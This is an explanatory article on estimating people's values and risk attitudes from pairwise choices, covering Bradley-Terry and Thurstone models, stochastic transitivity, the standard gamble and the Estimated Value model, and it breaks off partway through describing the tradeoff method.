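# Inferring values and risk attitudes from pairwise choices without a utility function or transitivity

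## What do a utility function and transitivity add to a list of choices?

Pairwise choices are choices between two options. Researchers ask for them because people who cannot put a number on how much they value something can usually still choose between it and an alternative. Economists and psychologists use the answers to estimate how much people value different outcomes and how they feel about risk. AI companies train their systems using people's comparisons of the systems' outputs.

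To infer someone's values from a list of their choices, an observer has to assume something about the chooser. Most methods assume a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that the chooser prefers the option with the higher number. They also assume transitivity, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

### Reading a small table

In this invented example, Ana chooses between a holiday, a laptop and a concert ticket, two at a time, and makes each comparison twenty times.

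| Pair | Times she took the first | Times she took the second |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday or laptop | 15 | 5 |
| Laptop or concert | 15 | 5 |
| Holiday or concert | 18 | 2 |

Ana chose the holiday over the laptop three times out of four. Without further assumptions, an observer can infer little else. The counts don't measure value in any unit, and because all three options are certain, her choices give no information about her attitude to risk.

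Choice counts alone don't establish even that Ana prefers the holiday to the laptop. Suppose the holiday seems better to her by 1 unit on three occasions in four, and the laptop seems better by 5 units on the fourth. She takes the holiday 75% of the time, yet on average the laptop is ahead by half a unit. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) points out that, in general, a choice frequency above one half reveals a preference only given some assumption about choice noise, the variation in repeated choices that does not reflect the underlying preference. It is enough to assume that the noise is symmetric, but the choice counts alone cannot confirm this because nobody observes the utilities that the noise disturbs.

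### From preferences to numbers

This paragraph ignores noise in the choices. A preference relation records, for pairs of options, which one the chooser finds at least as good as the other. It is complete if it covers every pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that whether people's preferences are complete depends on what a preference is. If preferring just means choosing, an experimenter can guarantee completeness by forcing a choice on every pair. If a preference is a judgement behind the choice, as most philosophers think, Ana may have no view on how holidays compare with laptops, and her forced choice may not reflect one. Under either definition, forcing a choice does not ensure transitivity. Ana could choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a preference cycle.

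For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when preferences are complete and transitive. A utility function rules out cycles, because a cycle would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), making u(A) larger than itself. Conversely, if preferences are complete and transitive, we can rank the options from worst to best and number them in that order.

Numbers of this kind are ordinal, which means only their order carries information. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe Ana's ranking no better than 1000, 2 and 1, so their averages can't be used to rank gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 from an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5. Renumbering the top option from 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, but the second gamble now wins with an average of 5.

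Cardinal utility adds the relative sizes of the gaps between options. The standard way to measure it goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Ana chooses between the laptop for certain and a lottery that yields the holiday with probability p and the concert otherwise, and we vary p until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at p = 3/4, the laptop's utility is three quarters of the way from the concert's to the holiday's, which is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so we cannot use these numbers to tell whether Ana wants the holiday more than her brother does.

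The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem uses four conditions on a person's preferences over lotteries. The preferences must be complete and transitive. They must be continuous, meaning that for any worse, middling and better option, some lottery between the worse and the better is exactly as good as the middling one. They must also satisfy independence, meaning that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. A person meets all four conditions if and only if the prizes can be assigned utilities so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability.

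Independence is the condition people most famously violate. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize. Many people choose a sure $2,400 over a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many people choose the 33% chance of $2,500. No assignment of utilities to the amounts fits both choices.

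### A curve over amounts

The lottery method takes a lot of questions. Researchers who work with money usually save effort by assuming a utility curve, most often a power of the amount:

U(x) = x^α

The exponent α represents risk attitude, which is how a person's liking for an option changes because its outcome is uncertain, when the probabilities are known. *Neural tracking of subjective value under risk and ambiguity in adolescence* follows the convention that an α of 1 is risk neutral, below 1 is risk averse and above 1 is risk seeking. For example, a person might choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. At α = 1, the gamble is worth 6 and the sure $5 is worth 5, so the person chooses the gamble. At α = 0.5, the gamble is worth half of 3.46, or 1.73, and the sure $5 is worth 2.24, so the person chooses the sure money. The preference switches at about α = 0.79, so a single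 choice shows whether the person's α is above or below that value.

A common extension handles ambiguity, where the chooser does not fully know the probabilities. It replaces the probability p with p − βA/2, where A is the share of the probability information that the experimenter hides and β is the person's ambiguity attitude. If the experimenter hides half of the information, a person with β = 0.65 treats a 50% chance as about 34%.

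Assuming a shape for the utility function lets a researcher summarize each person with one fitted number, but the assumed shape can be wrong. Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, describes a hypothetical person for whom an even chance of living 50 or 10 more years is as good as 19 years for certain. A researcher who allows only positive exponents can never predict a figure below 22.36 years. The full family also includes the logarithm at α = 0 and negative exponents (with a minus sign in front, so that more is still better), and at α = −0.52 it predicts 18.98 years for the same data. With negative exponents, however, the utility of zero becomes minus infinity. Wakker also warns against equating curvature with risk attitude outside expected utility theory, because people may overweight or underweight probabilities.

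None of this helps with Ana's table, because "a holiday" is not an amount that can be raised to a power. *Quantitative vs. Qualitative Outcomes* dealt with the same problem for medical outcomes by entering ranks into the curve as if they were amounts, from 1 for slight improvement to 4 for recovery.

### From values to choice frequencies

A utility curve alone predicts that a person makes the same choice every time. To allow for noise, researchers add a logistic choice rule. In the version that Korem, Duek and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling decision-making under uncertainty with qualitative outcomes*, fitted to monetary choices, the chance of taking the gamble is

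P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(γ × (value of sure option − value of gamble)))

where γ measures how sharply choices respond to a difference in value. For the person with α = 0.5 above, the sure $5 leads by about 0.5. With γ = 1 she still gambles 38% of the time, and with γ = 5 only 7%.

Take away the curve and keep the logistic rule, and what remains is the Bradley-Terry model. Each option i has a positive score s(i), with no formula linking the scores, and

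P(i over j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))

Equivalently, the chance is a logistic function of the difference between the logarithms of the scores. Scores of 9 for the holiday, 3 for the laptop and 1 for the concert give chances of 9/12, 3/4 and 9/10, which match Ana's table exactly. Only the ratios between the scores affect these chances. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) lists sports, psychometrics and the alignment of AI systems with human preferences among the uses of paired comparisons.

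Under the formula, three choices among any three options are as likely to form a cycle in one direction as in the other. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) presents this property as one possible foundation for the formula. In Ana's case, each direction has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, or 5.6%. Her scores are perfectly ordered, yet she still gives circular answers in about one round out of nine, so a single circular round is weak evidence of a preference cycle.

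The other classic model is older. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supposed in 1927 that the impression an item makes on a person fluctuates from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution. At each comparison the item with the higher momentary value wins. If item i has average value S(i) and spread σ(i), and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations, then

S(1) − S(2) = z × √(σ(1)² + σ(2)² − 2rσ(1)σ(2))

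where z is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the observed proportion of choices (0.67 for 75%). The full version needs at least five items before the equations outnumber the unknowns, and that assumes a constant r. For Ana's three items only the simplest version will do, with equal spreads and no correlation, where the gap is 1.414 × z. Fitted to her first two pairs, it predicts 91% for holiday over concert, against 90% from Bradley-Terry. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit very similarly in practice. Mathematically they are relatives: swap the normal fluctuations for double-exponential ones and Bradley-Terry comes out, as *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) notes.

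In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone states that his law needs no measured stimulus and so applies to "any qualitative series", such as a set of handwriting samples. Methods for estimating values without a curve over amounts have therefore existed for about a century.

### Transitivity for noisy choices

Transitivity has three versions when it is defined on choice frequencies instead of fixed preferences. They differ in how often a person who takes A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must take A over C.

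| Stochastic transitivity | Requirement | Triple that meets it (A–B, B–C, A–C) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A–C is at least 50% | 60, 80, 55 |
| Moderate | A–C is above the smaller of the other two, or all three are equal | 60, 80, 70 |
| Strong | A–C is at least the larger of the other two, and above it if both exceed 50% | 60, 80, 85 |

Each version includes the ones above it. The triple 60, 80, 45 fails all three, and it is a cycle in the frequencies.

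The Bradley-Terry and equal-spread Thurstonian models both imply the strong form. In both, the choice frequency depends only on the difference in value, and the difference between A and C is at least as large as the difference between A and B or between B and C. People's choices often violate strong transitivity. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Edward Russo in which prison inmates judged which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape but only 67% against the one with a different shape, and they split 50–50 between the two equal rectangles. Strong transitivity would require at least 85% in both comparisons. The choices still rank the rectangles consistently, but the percentages differ because unlike things are harder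 to compare.

He and Natenzon fix this by dividing the difference in utility by a distance between the two options, which brings choices between dissimilar options closer to 50–50. If the distances behave like ordinary distances, so that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B, the resulting models cover exactly the choice patterns that satisfy moderate transitivity. Without that restriction, they cover exactly the patterns that satisfy weak transitivity. Thurstone's full model, with unequal spreads, satisfies moderate transitivity.

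### Three assumptions, and a fourth

Three assumptions have now come up that are easy to run together:

- (a) a curve links value to a measured amount;
- (b) each item has one fixed number, and the item with the higher number wins more than half the time;
- (c) the items have a transitive ordering.

A utility curve assigns a number to every amount, so a method that assumes a curve also assumes that each option has a number. If higher numbers mean preferred options, preferences must be transitive, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. A method that drops the curve but keeps either the numbers or transitivity therefore still can't represent a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

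In a second table, Ana takes the holiday over the laptop 14 times in 20, the laptop over the concert 14 times in 20 and the concert over the holiday 14 times in 20. Each item wins 20 of its 40 comparisons. Bradley-Terry estimates depend on the choices only through each item's total wins, a property that Hamilton and colleagues trace to a 1963 derivation. The best fit therefore gives all three items the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The fit would be the same if the cycle ran in the other direction, or if there were 20,000 choices per pair in the same proportions. An analyst who looks only at the fitted scores will conclude that Ana is indifferent.

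The word "fixed" in (b) matters because transitive orderings that vary can produce a cycle when combined. An example from He and Natenzon has three orderings, A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, each holding a third of the time. They could belong to three groups of people or to one person in three moods. Every ordering is transitive, yet in the totals A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time.

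An analyst may also fix the order of the items before seeing any choices. Korem and colleagues did this for medical outcomes. They estimated a separate value for each outcome instead of fitting a curve, but they built each value by adding a non-negative increment to the one below, so "moderate improvement" could not be valued below "slight improvement". This constraint is sensible for their outcomes but can't be applied to holidays and laptops, which have no natural order. For such items they describe a categorical variant, in which the order is estimated from the choices. Each item still has a single number, so the model cannot represent cyclic preferences.

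| Family of methods | (a) Curve | (b) One number per item | (c) Transitive ordering | Order set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power curve with logistic rule | kept | kept | kept | yes, more is better |
| Item values built from increments | dropped | kept | kept | yes |
| Categorical item values, Bradley-Terry, Thurstonian | dropped | kept | kept | no |
| Utility difference divided by a distance | dropped | kept, plus a distance for each pair | kept | no |
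| Strength-of-preference function | dropped | dropped | dropped | no |

Reward models, the networks that AI developers train on comparisons to give each output one score, belong with Bradley-Terry in the third row. Only the strength-of-preference function in the last row can represent a cycle, because it assigns a number to each pair rather than to each item. It can also require estimating more parameters. For ten items, Bradley-Terry has nine free parameters, while a function with a separate value for every pair has 45.

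## How can a number be put on an outcome that has no quantity?

A qualitative outcome such as "moderate improvement" has no amount to put into a formula, so researchers use the chance of getting it, which is a number, as a measuring scale.

Suppose a patient finds a sure slight improvement exactly as good as a 40% chance of major improvement, with no improvement otherwise. If she follows expected utility and no improvement counts as zero, then

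value(slight) = 0.4 × value(major) + 0.6 × 0

and slight improvement is worth 0.4 of major improvement. Suppose she also finds slight improvement exactly as good as a 32% chance of complete recovery. Then major improvement must be worth 0.32 / 0.4 = 0.8 of complete recovery, although nobody has asked her to choose between those two.

If her legs are paralysed, "no improvement" means they stay paralysed, and a value of 0.4 for slight improvement puts it 40% of the way from no improvement to major improvement.

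### The standard gamble

Health researchers call the lottery method the standard gamble. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* (2025), interviewers used it to value breast reconstruction results described only in words. A patient might choose between a good result for certain and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent result and a 5% chance of a poor one. If she chose the gamble, the interviewer lowered the chance of an excellent result to 90%, then kept lowering it until she preferred the certain result. A patient who switched at about 80% would value a good result at about 0.8, on a scale where poor is 0 and excellent is 1.

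Reading the switching point as a value depends on expected utility. Many people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and they treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, allow for both. They assume that a person takes the sure outcome, with value U, as her starting point. The gamble then offers a gain of 1 − U if it succeeds and a loss of U if it fails. Setting the weighted gain equal to the weighted loss gives

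U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights she gives to the probabilities of gains and losses, and λ is the extra weight she puts on losses. If λ is 1 and she takes probabilities at face value, U equals p. If λ is 2, the patient who was indifferent at 40% values slight improvement at 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.2), or 0.25 of major improvement.

Lipman and colleagues asked 99 students to value three health states using both the standard gamble and the time trade-off, which finds how many years in full health are as good as a longer life in the state being valued. The two methods gave significantly different values for the same states, and the differences disappeared after the correction. This suggests that the uncorrected values reflect more than how good or bad each state is, though it doesn't prove that the corrected values are right.

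### The Estimated Value model

Korem and colleagues gave everyone a fixed list of choices and inferred the values from the pattern of answers, to avoid a separate search for every outcome. In their medical task, one option was always a guaranteed slight improvement. The other was usually a chance of a better outcome, set at 25%, 50% or 75% when the probability was known.

Someone whose choices contain no noise accepts a lottery that gives the better outcome with probability p when that outcome is worth more than 1/p times the sure one. Her answers therefore place each outcome in one of four bands of value.

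| Lotteries she accepts | Value of the better outcome, with slight improvement as 1 |
|---|---|
| None | below 1.33 |
| 75% only | 1.33 to 2 |
| 75% and 50% | 2 to 4 |
| All three | above 4 |

If a person's value lies near the edge of a band, choice noise leads her to accept the same lottery on some occasions and reject it on others. How often she accepts it helps to locate her value within the band.

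The Estimated Value model turns this reasoning into an equation. The subjective value of an option that yields outcome i is

SV = (P − β × A/2) × (ν₁ + ν₂ + … + νᵢ)

The second bracket is the value of the outcome. ν₁ is the value of slight improvement, and ν₂, ν₃ and ν₄ are the values that moderate improvement, major improvement and complete recovery each add in turn. Each person has her own four increments, and none of them can be negative.

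The first bracket is the ambiguity-adjusted probability from the extended power curve, with P set to 0.5 for every ambiguous lottery. If the experimenters hide half of the information, the true chance could be anything from 25% to 75%. A person with an ambiguity attitude of β = 1 acts as if it were 25%, the worst case. A person with β = 0 acts as if it were 50%, and one with β = −1 as if it were 75%. *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* (2026) uses the same term with the sign reversed and describes ambiguity-averse people as pessimistic about what is under the cover.

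The model has no exponent for risk attitude, because any dislike of gambling ends up in the values themselves.

The same logistic rule as before gives the chance of taking the lottery. Suppose a person values slight improvement at 6.93 and major improvement at 22.97, the averages in one of the samples, and γ is 1. A 50% chance of major improvement is worth 11.5 to her, and she takes it 99% of the time. A 25% chance is worth 5.7, and she takes it 23% of the time. If the experimenters hide half of the information about the first lottery and her β is 0.65, it is worth 7.8 to her and she takes it 69% of the time.

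These values have no unit. If we double every ν and halve γ, every predicted choice stays the same, so we can learn only the ratios between the values from the choices. The overall size of the values comes from assumptions the researchers make before fitting.

Those assumptions are part of a hierarchical Bayesian fit. Bayesian fitting starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each unknown, and updates it using the choices. A hierarchical fit treats each person's increments as draws from a group distribution, whose mean and spread it estimates at the same time. Korem and colleagues gave the group mean of every increment the same prior, a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, cut off at zero. Their prior for the average β had a mean of 0.65, which corresponds to moderate ambiguity aversion.

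The group affects the estimate for a person most when her own choices contain little information. Someone who accepts every lottery that offers a chance of complete recovery shows that she values it at least four times as much as slight improvement. Her choices would be the same whether she valued it five times as much or fifty, so the estimate for her depends heavily on the other participants and on the prior.

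### What people's choices implied

The researchers fitted the model to 66 people tested in person and 332 tested online. In the medical task, participants imagined that a car accident had injured their spine. They chose between a known treatment, which would bring slight improvement, and an experimental one, which might bring more improvement or none. In a matching monetary task, they chose between $5 for certain and a chance of $5, $8, $12 or $25. All the outcomes were hypothetical.

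Half of the lotteries were risky, with a bag of red and blue chips showing the probability. The other half were ambiguous, with a grey bar covering 24%, 50% or 74% of the bag. The in-person participants saw each lottery four times. Twelve of their 84 monetary choices were attention checks that offered a chance of $5 or a sure $5.

The online participants saw each lottery twice. Their data came from an earlier study, *Quantitative vs. Qualitative Outcomes*, which gives their amounts as $500 to $2,500. These amounts are a hundred times larger but in the same ratios.

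Averaged over participants, the medical values were:

| Outcome | In person: increment | In person: total | Online: increment | Online: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight improvement | 6.93 | 6.93 | 8.63 | 8.63 |
| Moderate improvement | 9.00 | 15.93 | 12.62 | 21.25 |
| Major improvement | 7.04 | 22.97 | 4.66 | 25.91 |
| Complete recovery | 4.18 | 27.15 | 2.37 | 28.28 |

In both samples, the step from slight to moderate improvement adds the most value and the last step to complete recovery adds the least. Moderate improvement is worth 59% as much as complete recovery in the in-person sample and 75% as much in the online sample. Numbering the outcomes 1 to 4 and treating the steps as equal would hide these differences.

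The small step from major improvement to complete recovery is the least secure part of the result. In person, complete recovery averages 3.9 times the value of slight improvement, close to the point where a person accepts even the 25% lottery. For anyone above that point, the lotteries can't measure how much higher her value is. Lotteries with smaller chances, such as 5% or 10%, would settle whether people really see so little difference between the two outcomes.

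The method also can't fit values for people who never gamble. For this reason, *Quantitative vs. Qualitative Outcomes* excluded 53 participants from its monetary models and 17 from its medical ones in the first round of the online study. The fitted values therefore leave out the most cautious people.

Ambiguity attitude (β) has the same meaning in both tasks, so it can be compared between them. A one-unit difference in β for money went with a difference in β for medical outcomes of 0.76 in person and 0.37 online. Korem and colleagues conclude that ambiguity attitudes are consistent across domains, but participants did both tasks at about the same time, so some of the agreement may come from how they felt that day. When *Quantitative vs. Qualitative Outcomes* repeated its tasks after nine months, a person's two estimates of β correlated at only 0.18 for money and 0.27 for medical outcomes.

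### Free values against a power curve

Nobody knows the true value of "major improvement", so the medical task can't show whether the estimates are right. The monetary task offers a partial check, because a power curve can use the dollar amounts, which the Estimated Value model can't. Korem and colleagues compared the models using leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model predicts each choice from all the others. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to people's actual choices, so a score closer to zero is better.

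| Model | In person, money | In person, medical | Online, money | Online, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated Value | −1,563 | −1,412 | −3,788 | −4,102 |
| Power curve | −1,911 | not fitted | −5,212 | not fitted |
| Power curve with occasional random choices | −1,976 | not fitted | −5,798 | not fitted |
| No personal parameters | −3,457 | −2,930 | −11,033 | −9,515 |

In both samples, the Estimated Value model predicted monetary choices better than the power curve, even though only the curve uses the dollar amounts. If the scores cover all 84 choices from each in-person participant, the Estimated Value model gave the actual choice a probability of about 75% on geometric average, against 71% for the power curve. Online, with 49 choices each, the figures are about 79% and 73%. Estimating each value freely gives a model more room to fit noise, but the scoring method penalizes this, and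 the researchers also ran simulations to check for it.

The curve may do worse because it has only one exponent to fit all the prizes, and in both samples the largest prize is worth less than a curve fitted to the smaller ones would predict. In person, the average estimated monetary values were 7.22 for $5, 11.35 for $8, 17.58 for $12 and 26.35 for $25. A power curve through the values for $5 and $8 has an exponent of 0.96. The exponent is 1.02 for a curve through the values for $5 and $12, but only 0.80 for one through those for $5 and $25. Online, the same three exponents are 0.68, 0.70 and 0.49.

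Korem and colleagues suggest that people judge each amount against the lowest and highest on offer, so that every set of prizes has its own curve. But they tested only power curves, and a different formula that flattens at the top might do as well as free values. Their prior may also contribute to the result, since it assigns the same expected increment to the step from $12 to $25 as to the step from $5 to $8. The comparison is good evidence against the power curve in this task, but it doesn't show that people lack a utility curve for money.

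The medical comparison is much weaker evidence. The only other model in the table numbers the outcomes from 1 to 4 and uses the same attitudes for everyone, and the researchers call it a "straw man". A fairer comparison would have been with the model from *Quantitative vs. Qualitative Outcomes*, which also uses ranks but has a separate exponent and ambiguity attitude for each person.

### Outcomes without a natural order

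The Estimated Value model overstates small differences because it fixes the order of the outcomes in advance. If a person sees no difference in value between major improvement and complete recovery, the estimate of that last increment can err only upward, so its average is slightly above zero.

The categorical variant drops the cumulative sum, gives each outcome its own value, and estimates the order of the outcomes from the choices. Korem and colleagues give the example of choosing between an apple and a 50% chance of two oranges. They compared the variant with the main model on their own data, where the outcomes have an obvious order. They say the approach "should be empirically tested" for options like apples and oranges.

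Such a test would need a different set of choices. Suppose the apple is always the sure option and the orange is always the prize in a lottery. Someone who prefers apples will refuse every lottery, and so will someone who likes oranges slightly more, because even a 75% chance of an orange is worth less to her than a sure apple. The choices show only that an orange is worth less than 1.33 apples. The medical task avoids this problem by using the worst of the four improvements as the sure option. With unordered items, the experimenter doesn't know in advance which is worst, and would have to use several items as the sure option.

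### The comparisons nobody made

Using a single sure option also means that the experiment can't detect a preference cycle. Consider three of the options:

- slight improvement for certain;
- a 50% chance of moderate improvement;
- a 25% chance of complete recovery.

The experiment could not detect a cycle of preferences, which takes at least three options, because every choice included the same sure outcome. Suppose a participant preferred the sure improvement to the chance of moderate improvement, the chance of moderate improvement to the chance of recovery, and the chance of recovery to the sure improvement. The experiment would record the first and third preferences but miss the second, since participants never chose between two lotteries.

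The model therefore assumes transitivity, and the data can't contradict that assumption. It matters whenever someone uses the estimates to compare two outcomes that participants never compared directly. The patient at the start of this section valued major improvement at 0.8 of complete recovery only through comparisons with slight improvement. If her preferences are cyclic, she might not be indifferent between a sure major improvement and an 80% chance of recovery. The basic standard gamble has the same limitation because it compares each intermediate outcome only with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

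### One value per item, without lotteries

Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, estimated values for items that have no set order, and asked people to compare many different pairs. Their items included 24 rewards (such as a chocolate cookie), 24 punishments (such as being laughed at) and 24 efforts (such as filling in an administrative form). Participants rated each item, then made 48 choices between two rewards, 48 between two punishments and 48 between two efforts. Finally, they accepted or refused 144 trade-offs, such as making an effort to get a reward.

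The model gives each item one hidden value V for each person and uses it in all three tasks:

- rating = logistic(b₁ × V)
- chance of choosing left over right = logistic(b₂ × (V(left) − V(right)))
- chance of accepting = logistic(b₃ × (V(benefit) − V(cost)))

The second line is the Bradley-Terry model with an adjustable slope. By itself it can't show how good rewards are in general, because adding 3 to every reward's value changes none of the differences. The ratings and the trade-offs supply that information. Trade-offs also put cookies and paperwork on the same scale, which is part of what probabilities do in a standard gamble. As in the Estimated Value model, the unit is arbitrary.

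To check the method, the researchers simulated 1,000 people with known values and tried to recover those values from the simulated answers. They also tested real volunteers twice, four weeks apart, and analysed the results from the 67 who completed both visits satisfactorily.

| Correlation | Effort | Punishment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and recovered average value (simulated people) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
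| True and recovered spread between items (simulated people) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average value at first and second visit (real people) | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

For single items in the simulation, the correlation between true and recovered values averaged above 0.8. The four-week figures are for a person's average over all items of one kind, so they don't show whether she would value a single item, such as the cookie, the same way a month later. A correlation of 0.53 could reflect measurement error or real changes in how tiring people found things. Simpler measures that didn't use the model were about as stable, sometimes slightly more so.

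Jaffré and colleagues tested the hidden values by holding back six choices of each type, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the missing ones, repeating this twelve times for each person. The hidden values predicted the missing choices better than the person's own ratings did, although the evidence was weak for choices between two efforts (p = 0.09). *Quantitative vs. Qualitative Outcomes* had also found that participants' ratings of the monetary prizes predicted their choices less well than the ranks 1 to 4 did. People's ratings of outcomes are related to the values implied by their choices, but the two are not interchangeable.

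When fitted to all the data, the model matched 96% of choices between two items. This is weaker evidence for a single transitive scale than it looks, because each item appeared in only about four of those choices. The model therefore had one free value for every two choices and could adjust to many inconsistencies.

The same volunteers squeezed a handgrip for hypothetical prizes of one cent to €20, which gave separate measures of how much they cared about reward and about effort. Neither measure correlated significantly with the hidden values (r = −0.11 for reward and −0.18 for effort). Jaffré and colleagues suggest that the tasks capture different parts of motivation, because people make a real effort with the handgrip but only imagine one in the other task.

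## Can risk attitude be separated from value?

The values in the previous section come from choices between a sure outcome and a lottery, and they are correct only if people take probabilities at face value. Someone who treats a 50% chance as a 25% chance will turn down many lotteries. An analyst who doesn't know this will conclude that that person sees little difference between the prize and the sure outcome.

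### Two explanations for the same choices

Suppose a person weights a probability p as p^g. If g is 1, she takes probabilities at face value. If g is 2, a 50% chance counts as only 25%, which makes her risk averse. If g is 0.5, a 25% chance counts as 50%, which makes her risk seeking. Item i has value u(i) to her, and getting nothing has value zero. She is indifferent between a sure item s and a lottery that gives item i with probability p when

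u(s) = p^g × u(i)

Now raise both sides to the power 1/g:

u(s)^(1/g) = p × u(i)^(1/g)

The second equation describes someone who uses probabilities as stated and values each item at u^(1/g). Raising two positive numbers to the same positive power never changes which is larger, so these two people always make the same choice.

For example, a person might be indifferent between a sure item and a 25% chance of a prize. If g is 1, the sure item is worth a quarter of the prize. If g is 0.5, it is worth half the prize, because 0.25 raised to the power 0.5 is 0.5. Her indifference could therefore mean that she values the prize four times as much as the sure item, or that she values it twice as much and likes to gamble.

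More lotteries of the same kind don't help separate risk attitude from value. A choice between two single-prize lotteries depends on how p^g × u(i) compares with q^g × u(j), and the same step removes g. The patient in the previous section, whose answers implied that a sure major improvement was as good as an 80% chance of complete recovery, should be indifferent at 80% whatever her g is, so that answer is no evidence about g. A different answer would suggest that her weights are not a power of p or that her preferences are not transitive.

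Choice noise doesn't reliably separate the two explanations either. If the chance of choosing an option depends on the ratio of the two values, both explanations also predict the same choice frequencies. If it depends on the difference between the values, as in the Estimated Value model, the predicted frequencies differ slightly, so one could estimate g, but the estimate would depend on assuming the right form of noise.

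Korem and colleagues could not straightforwardly compare risk attitudes for money and for health because their estimated values include risk attitude. The values also depend on g, which is unknown. The table shows what their in-person medical averages become under three settings of g, if the averages are treated as one person's values.

| Outcome, as a share of complete recovery | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 2 |
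|---|---|---|---|
| Slight improvement | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Moderate improvement | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Major improvement | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Complete recovery | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outcomes have the same order in every column, but the sizes of the steps differ. With g = 2, the largest step is from moderate to major improvement instead of from slight to moderate, and the last step is no longer the smallest. The finding that complete recovery is worth little more than major improvement therefore depends on an assumption about how people treat probabilities.

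A lottery in which both results are worth something can help separate risk attitude from value. This person could be offered a choice between a sure moderate improvement and a lottery with an even chance of slight improvement or complete recovery. If she gives the better result a weight of 0.5^g and the worse one the remaining weight, she chooses the lottery when g = 1, because it is worth 0.63 and the sure outcome 0.59. When g = 2, the lottery is worth 0.30 and the sure outcome 0.34, so she takes the sure outcome. The participants never saw a lottery like this, because every lottery in the experiment gave either one prize or nothing.

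### Varying the amounts

We can also separate value from risk attitude by varying how much of each good is on offer. Suppose someone is indifferent between a pear and 8 grapes, and between a 50% chance of a pear and 2 grapes for certain. If each grape is worth the same to her, halving the probability cuts the value to a quarter, so g is 2.

Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, estimate relative value and risk attitude together in this way. With g for their risk exponent, the chance of choosing good C over good E is

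P(C over E) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η × ln(R)))

R = (ρ × q(C) × p(C)^g) / (q(E) × p(E)^g)

where q is the quantity of each good, p is the probability of getting it, ρ is the value of one unit of C measured in units of E, and η measures how consistently choices follow value. Choices between sure amounts give ρ, and choices that also vary the probabilities give g.

They fitted this formula to the choices of 20 simulated neural networks, which had learned by trial and error to pick the more valuable offer. The estimates of ρ closely matched the relative values used in training. The networks' risk exponents lay between 0.8 and 1.2 and averaged about 1. The approach comes from research on animals and people. *Logistic analysis of choice data* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) describes a range of such models.

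The formula assumes that ten units of a good are worth ten times as much as one. This was true for the networks, because the researchers made the reward proportional to the quantity, but it may not be true for people. If the value of n grapes is the square root of n, then 2 grapes are worth half as much as 8, and the person in the example gives the 50% chance a weight of exactly one half. Her answers are consistent with either a dislike of risk or each additional grape being worth less to her. In general, if value is the quantity raised to a power a, single-prize lotteries reveal only the ratio of a to g.

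Assuming the wrong curve can also mislead researchers about how people make decisions. Peel and Zhang (2012), in *On the potential for observational equivalence in experiments on risky choice*, showed that this can happen when a researcher assumes a power curve but the true curve has another shape. Choices generated by a model from Harry Markowitz, which leaves probabilities unweighted, can then appear to support cumulative prospect theory, in which people weight them.

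Moderate improvement has no quantity to vary, so the full formula can't apply to it. The pear example suggests a partial solution, since only the grapes came in different amounts. A researcher could measure both a sure medical outcome and a chance of it against sums of money. People would have to trade health for money, and the researcher would have to know how the value of money rises with the amount.

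### Making the probability weight cancel

Wakker and Deneffe proposed the tradeoff method in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996). The method measures utility without assuming how people weight probabilities. In one of their experiments, people imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between two operations. How long they would live depended on both the operation and the disease.

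1. With the usual operation, a patient lives 5 years if she has the first disease and 6 if she has the second. With the new one, she lives 2 years if she has the first disease and Y if she has the second. She states the Y that makes the operations equally good. Call it x₁.
2. Replace the 6 years with x₁ and leave the 5 and the 2 unchanged. She states a new Y, called x₂.
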